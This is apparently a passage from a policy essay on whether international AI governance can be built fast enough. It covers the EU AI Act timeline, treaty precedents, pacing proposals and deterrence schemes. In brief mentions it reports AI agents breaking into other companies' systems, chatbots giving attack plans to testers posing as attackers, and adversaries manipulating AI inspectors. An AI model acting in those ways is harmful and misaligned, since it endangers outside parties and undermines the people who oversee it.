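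### How long the EU's binding rules took

The EU AI Act is the most demanding law now in force for frontier developers. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

| Step | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the Act | April 21, 2021 | – |
| The European Parliament votes to add duties for foundation models | June 14, 2023 | 2.1 |
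| The Act enters into force | August 1, 2024 | 3.3 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI apply | February 2, 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 4.3 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | 5.3 |
| Most rules for high-risk uses apply (originally August 2026) | December 2, 2027 | 6.6 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | August 2, 2028 | 7.3 |

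The first proposal predates ChatGPT and contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier systems. Counting from the Parliament's vote in June 2023 may be fairer for those systems, which makes L about 26 months to a binding duty and 38 months to enforcement. If the recent growth rate estimated by METR continued, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow more than 400-fold in 38 months.

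The Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly the developer may build the next one. But the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond any voluntary commitment described so far.

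The Act partly addresses the weaknesses of a training-compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below it if that model is as capable as those above it. These powers resemble the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits, and they may matter more for keeping up with AI than how quickly the EU passed the original Act.

The postponements affect hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses, not frontier models. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

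The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers experiments inside AI companies. If they are right, the EU could control the release of a dangerous model but might have little say over a company that used the model internally to build a stronger one.

### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2019, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, set up a committee to study whether the world needed a treaty on AI. A second committee began drafting the treaty in 2022, and it opened for signature on September 5, 2024, five years after the work began. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day.

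Signatories must ratify the treaty before it binds them. It takes effect about three months after five have done so, including at least three of the organisation's members. A year after the signing ceremony, fewer than five had ratified it.

The convention requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It largely exempts national security and research, and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. It has no inspectors and sets no limit on capabilities. The process was slow even though the terms were mild, which suggests that negotiators can't always save time by choosing weaker terms. But they had to satisfy dozens of governments, which a pact between the United States and China would not require.

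### UN, American and British initiatives

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence but doesn't recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. Neither body can make binding decisions. The panel could still shorten later talks by settling some facts in advance, as the scientists in Geneva did for the nuclear test ban.

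The US government introduced a voluntary review in June 2026, in which developers can give it access to a model for 30 days before release. The review helps coordination because federal testers gain experience and see models early. But the testers can't block a release, and a developer in a hurry can skip the review. A release review also comes too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using a model only internally.

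Britain's plan is the broadest but the least developed. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will promote it in 2027 during its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that a compact he could sign would contain principles rather than limits. Burnham's government has also indicated that it will put international principles ahead of its own AI bill, so British law may have to wait for the negotiations.

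### Safety in parallel, or limits now?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has argued for "safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each do safety work at home rather than make it depend on a joint agreement. The two countries wouldn't need to trust or inspect each other. Each has its own reasons to keep AI agents out of its power grid, and each can start immediately. The testers, standards and reporting rules they developed would also be useful if they later wanted a treaty.

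Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that the countries start their talks with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warns that even this could be difficult because the governments distrust each other.

Parallel work does much less to reduce the pressure to race. A government that makes its own laboratories safer still has a reason to hurry, because it fears that its rival will pull ahead. In Gan's model of three laboratories, those that had to spend more on safety also spent more on capabilities, so the risk fell much less than under a common limit. Countries differ from laboratories, but two governments that each wanted to win would have the same incentive.

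The main argument for negotiating limits now is that such agreements usually take years, and waiting makes cheating harder to detect and respond to. Starting talks before both sides are ready to sign may therefore be worthwhile. But Trump rejects strong limits, and the tools for verifying anything milder than a complete stop are mostly unfinished. If American negotiators demanded a limit on training today, they would probably have to contradict their president, and they couldn't offer China a reliable way to verify it.

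Abiri proposes a step between these positions. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent had already put pre-release testing on the American agenda, though China's published summary doesn't mention it. Each government could enforce such a requirement under its own law and compare methods with the other without showing it any models. This would be parallel safety work with some shared content, and it would give the dialogue a more definite result than an agreement to meet again.

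## Whether coordination can be built in time

If a limit on AI took as long to bring into force as New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, the most capable AI models would gain about 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the meantime, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the dispute over whether an agreement can come soon enough is about facts, such as how soon AI will be able to improve itself without human help.

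### Past agreements measured in AI progress

For each of five durations, the table applies three recent growth rates: 14 points a year on Epoch's index, 29 points a year on Anthropic's loosely comparable internal index, and a doubling every nine months in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter.

| Case | Time taken | Points at 14 a year | Points at 29 a year | Compute doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
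| INPO, the American nuclear industry's inspectorate | 7 months | 8 | 17 | 0.8 |
| New START | 1.8 years | 25 | 52 | 2.4 |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models, from the Parliament's vote to enforcement | 38 months | 44 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Montreal Protocol | about 6 years | 84 | 174 | 8 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 8.4 years | 118 | 244 | 11.2 |

In 38 months at the lower rate, the index would rise by almost as much as it has from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2.

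These conversions assume that AI advances steadily, but lately it hasn't. The frontier rose from 150 to 174 between August 2025 and November 2026, or about 19 points a year. If it rose 14 points in the first year of a negotiation like New START's and then at 28 points a year, the total would be 36 points instead of 25. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, and that AI's growing share of the work explains most of the change. If that is the cause, each stronger model could raise the rate again, and a linear projection would understate how far AI gets during long talks.

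Trends can also slow. In 2023 the computing power of chips sold was growing about sixfold a year. Extrapolating that rate would have given 4.7 doublings in the time New START took, rather than 2.4.

The largest numbers in the table are the least informative, because nobody knows what a model 118 points above today's best could do, or whether the scale would still work. The index also doesn't show when AI will become too dangerous to control, and an agreement has to be in place before then.

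### The argument that time will run out

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that some people in AI safety have given up on a political solution. These people fear that AI may soon train stronger successors by itself, perhaps by next summer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, estimates about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

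Suppose the chance of superintelligence arriving stays at one third for each year in which it hasn't yet arrived. An agreement that took 1.8 years, like New START, would have a 48% chance of being reached before superintelligence, since (2/3)^1.8 = 0.48. The chance would be 28% for an agreement that took as long as the EU's rules, and only 3% for one that took as long as the Partial Test Ban. An agreement reached in seven months, the time the nuclear utilities needed, would have a 79% chance.

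Christiano concludes from this that people will probably need to slow AI down, not that they can't. The pessimists doubt that they will, partly because of the financial losses it could cause. Roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on AI, according to Axios, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares. If a slowdown halved their value, Americans would lose about a sixth of their wealth, and few politicians would want to be blamed for that.

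Anthropic went public in November, at a valuation that Hashim and colleagues put at $1.3 trillion and Kornbluh at $1.5 trillion. The company warned in its filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and investors bought the shares anyway. But investors don't punish every delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the company's latest steps to slow down, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Those steps were small, and AI stocks had fallen after the companies' September statements, so investors would probably be less willing to accept a long pause.

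Fear of China adds to the pressure. President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. If they are right, the United States could remove part of this obstacle to coordination.

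*The Tragedy of Productivity*, revised in November 2026, makes a more general version of the pessimists' case. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and rates coordination as harder for AI on most of them. Chemical and biological weapons, for example, were unreliable and often worked less well than conventional ones, so states gave up little by banning them. On the paper's "Tragedy Index", advanced AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs.

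These ratings are the author's own judgements. The paper's list of players in the race also includes universities, open-source projects and companies that only use AI, which makes agreement look harder than it would be for a rule that applied only to frontier developers. The paper doesn't establish that each player gains by racing whatever the others do. If no player gains by racing alone, the players mainly need assurance that the others won't race, which is an easier problem.

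The best argument that coordination can be built in time is that governments sometimes move much faster than usual. On November 18, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for state powers to cap AI's self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would start working with the legislature on the report's recommendations in January. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, calls relying on companies to pace themselves "a terrible plan" and thinks people in the San Francisco Bay Area underestimate how quickly Congress can act.

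A California law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so this reply is more convincing about domestic law than about treaties. Much also depends on how soon AI can do AI research without people. If that is six months away, only measures already drafted are likely to help, but if it is five years away, even the EU's pace might be fast enough.

### Preparing before a crisis

A more hopeful view is that governments can agree in time if they set up ways to coordinate before they need them. Few companies develop frontier AI, and one manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips they use, so regulators would know whom to deal with and where to look. A crisis could then create the political will to act, as the ozone hole did for the Montreal Protocol.

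RAND, an American research organisation, recommends a version of this approach, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Because nobody knows how the next few years will go, RAND wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. The government would learn to track frontier systems and their compute at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying possible agreements, and write "break-glass" plans for emergencies. RAND aims partly to secure an American advantage, which China wouldn't welcome, but the two countries could use many of the same tools to verify compliance with a joint limit.

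Legislators could prepare laws in the same way. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), who works in AI safety, wants an ambitious bill ready for when a serious accident makes it possible to pass. The post gives two precedents. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the CARES Act became law two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19. The Epoch index would rise by less than two points in 45 days.

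However, neither of those laws needed a rival's consent. Speed can also produce bad law. People involved in writing one AI bill showed ethanelasky draft conditions for the outside evaluators that the government would license. Some versions would allow only for-profit companies, or exclude anyone who takes money from funders linked to the laboratories. Such rules might bar METR and several other established evaluators. Most of the bills now before Congress are also more modest than pacing. The exception on the post's list is a ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

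The main objection is that crises have already happened and have produced little. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Declarations, a voluntary accord and an agreement to hold talks with China followed, but no joint limit did. In November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators, posing as attackers, had obtained from four leading chatbots usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid. It said each plan had taken them less than 12 hours. Kornbluh notes that Trump still said he opposed "anything to control" the technology.

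The forecaster Nate Silver thinks a bigger shock would change that. He predicts, with medium confidence, that political opinion would shift very quickly after one major AI disruption to banking or aviation. So this approach depends on a crisis that is large enough to move governments, small enough to survive, and early enough to leave time for a response. The July incident was a small warning, but it is no guarantee that a larger one will come before an irreversible accident.

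### Slowing the race first

Developers could slow down first to give institutions more time. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology.

The measures proposed so far would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

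| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | – |

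These are medians from wide ranges. The first row is also based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the figure in the last row is slightly too low. A six-week delay gains only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total.

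Whether slowing down first already requires coordination depends on how long the slowdown lasts:

- *Weeks.* A developer can wait 14 days on its own, as Anthropic has promised to do.
- *Months.* A legal wait of 60 to 90 days needs a legislature but no agreement among the companies. If only American companies waited, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up anything from less than half to all of America's lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months.
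- *Years.* A slowdown longer than the lead needs China to slow down too, or the United States to accept falling behind.

A short slowdown doesn't require a treaty, but it doesn't leave enough time to negotiate one at the usual speed either. Five months is less than a quarter of the time New START took. A larger slowdown would help more. If superintelligence has a one-third chance of arriving each year, an agreement that takes 1.8 years has a 48% chance of coming first. If developers halved the hazard rate, that chance would rise to 69%.

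Lifland would therefore start with a bigger step. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing. This plan begins without coordination and risks part of America's lead to try to achieve it. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

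Their dispute stems from a disagreement about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra research would achieve a lot, and a domestic slowdown might provide some of that time. Lifland thinks it will take many years before anyone can be confident that superintelligent AI would be safe. If Lifland is right, any lead the United States has is too short, and an international agreement is necessary.

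### Using AI to negotiate and to check

AI might also make institutions faster. The best-known experiment on this is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and offered the one it expected the group to rank highest. Members then criticised the statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also often moved closer together, and the researchers found similar results in an online assembly representative of the British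 public.

The AI did only somewhat better than an even split of 50%, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The setting was also very different from an arms-control negotiation. Participants had no secrets to protect and nothing to gain by lying. The statement they agreed on didn't oblige them to do anything, so nobody had to worry about cheating. A government would also have to trust that the mediator didn't favour the other side, which would be difficult if a company in either country had built it.

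Better mediation would save little time if negotiators already know what they could agree on. An AI that drafted the Partial Test Ban instantly would have saved ten days out of more than eight years. AI could have saved more time on New START, which took 22 months, 12 of them for negotiation and most of the rest for ratification. If AI had halved the negotiating time, the treaty would have taken 16 months. The Epoch index would rise 19 points in 16 months, compared with 25 in 22 months.

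Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Habermas Machine as evidence that AI can improve political deliberation. But they think it implausible that technical progress alone could produce a political agreement between the United States and China. Legislatures need time to deliberate and cultures need time to adjust. A race makes deliberation harder because companies that fear losing their ideas become more secretive, which leaves the public with less information.

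Checking compliance is a more promising use of AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence could help to monitor arms-control agreements, reduce misunderstandings and perhaps let countries make binding commitments. Cheaper monitoring would be valuable, since halving its cost in Gan's model let a pause hold about a year longer. But AI this capable may arrive at the same time as the danger. Rendall and colleagues also warn that adversaries can manipulate today's frontier systems, so relying on AI for inspections would give cheats a new weakness to exploit.

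AI could therefore save a lot of time if technical work, such as designing inspections or reading records, is causing the delay. It would save much less if leaders don't want an agreement yet, as Khrushchev didn't until 1963.

### Deterrence or a secure lead instead of agreement

States may be able to restrain one another without a formal agreement. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing to build superintelligence. Under their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), any country that tried would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres.

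MAIM needs no ratification, so it could start sooner than a treaty. It would still be coordination, because each country would hold back only if the others did. Each would also need to find out what its rivals were building, as under a treaty, but without inspectors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but doubt that it would last. Threatening data centres doesn't stop people from improving algorithms and chips, which could eventually let developers advance the frontier without large data centres. Sabotage may also get harder as AI finds and fixes the flaws that attackers use. Countries could then threaten each other only with missiles, and one might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden training run was under way there.

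The scheme also works only if governments already believe that superintelligence is dangerous and that a rival would attack. Otherwise they have no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence could gain some time, and that it deserves most attention if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance looks imminent.

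Others would rely on staying ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive economic and military advantage, so the free world had to keep its lead to survive. If he is right, the winner could impose safety rules on everyone else instead of negotiating them.

A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. A large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal the model. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can withstand the best-resourced states. A rival that expected permanent defeat would also have a strong motive to attack first.

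Racing leaves less time for safety research too. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A country could then be first to build a system that it can't control. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.

A secure lead requires that rivals can't stop the leader in time, whereas deterrence requires that they can, so better evidence on how well states can detect and disable a protected AI project would weaken the case for one of the two strategies. Neither has had a real test, but the evidence on security so far is worse for the secure lead.

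### Whether pacing is needed, and who should control it

Some critics think the companies want regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which here means using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, discusses Sacks's comparison of an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers. Sacks expects long queues of models awaiting approval, and an advantage for China, which wouldn't accept the same limits. In September he dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, thinks this called their bluff.

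The dare was partly fair, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their own work without permission. But a company acting alone can't make its rivals slow down, and an agreement among the companies to do so might break antitrust law.

Amodei responds to the concern about regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that burden frontier companies and spare smaller ones, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States does. The restaurant comparison is weak because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars of computing power, as building frontier AI does. Whether capture is happening depends on the details of each rule, especially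 the cost of compliance for a company just below the frontier, which economists could measure.

Other critics want AI regulated but don't trust Anthropic to design the system. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic prepared to go public despite his worries.

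Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned $80,000 would eventually apply to work for the company they were checking. If funders with a stake in Anthropic matched the higher salary, the evaluators would depend on those funders instead. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

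Amodei's November proposal for a legal duty to admit evaluators would partly address this concern, because companies couldn't turn them away, but it leaves open who would pay them. Researchers could test Karpf's worry by recording how often evaluators publish findings that embarrass a company, and how many later take jobs at companies they evaluated.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that pacing is necessary. He argues in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, that the outside world already slows AI down. An AI that books travel or runs part of a company has to learn from mistakes in real organisations, where errors are expensive and people are reluctant to be experimented on. Narayanan therefore expects AI to transform the economy gradually over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. He would rather address specific dangers directly.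 To guard against AI-assisted bioterrorism, for example, he would tighten the screening of materials for making pathogens, and he considers a pause one of the least effective responses.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, replies that he is describing how long AI takes to reach the most cautious users. She says the first disaster could come much sooner, from people who ignore the rules or from inside a company that uses AI mainly to build better AI. Both could be right, because hospitals might take decades to adopt AI fully while AI laboratories automate their research in two years. A law meant to prevent loss of control would have to keep up with the laboratories.

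They did agree on evidence that could settle much of the dispute. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine looking inside AI companies and seeing systems that worked at the level of team leaders, made purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views. Since then, Anthropic has estimated that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and OpenAI's agents have attacked outside companies. This evidence supports Cotra's worry that danger can arise inside AI companies before the wider economy changes much, but it falls short of the broad authority she described, because research is only one part of what a company does. Narayanan and many people who want to pace AI development support giving outsiders a clearer view inside AI companies.
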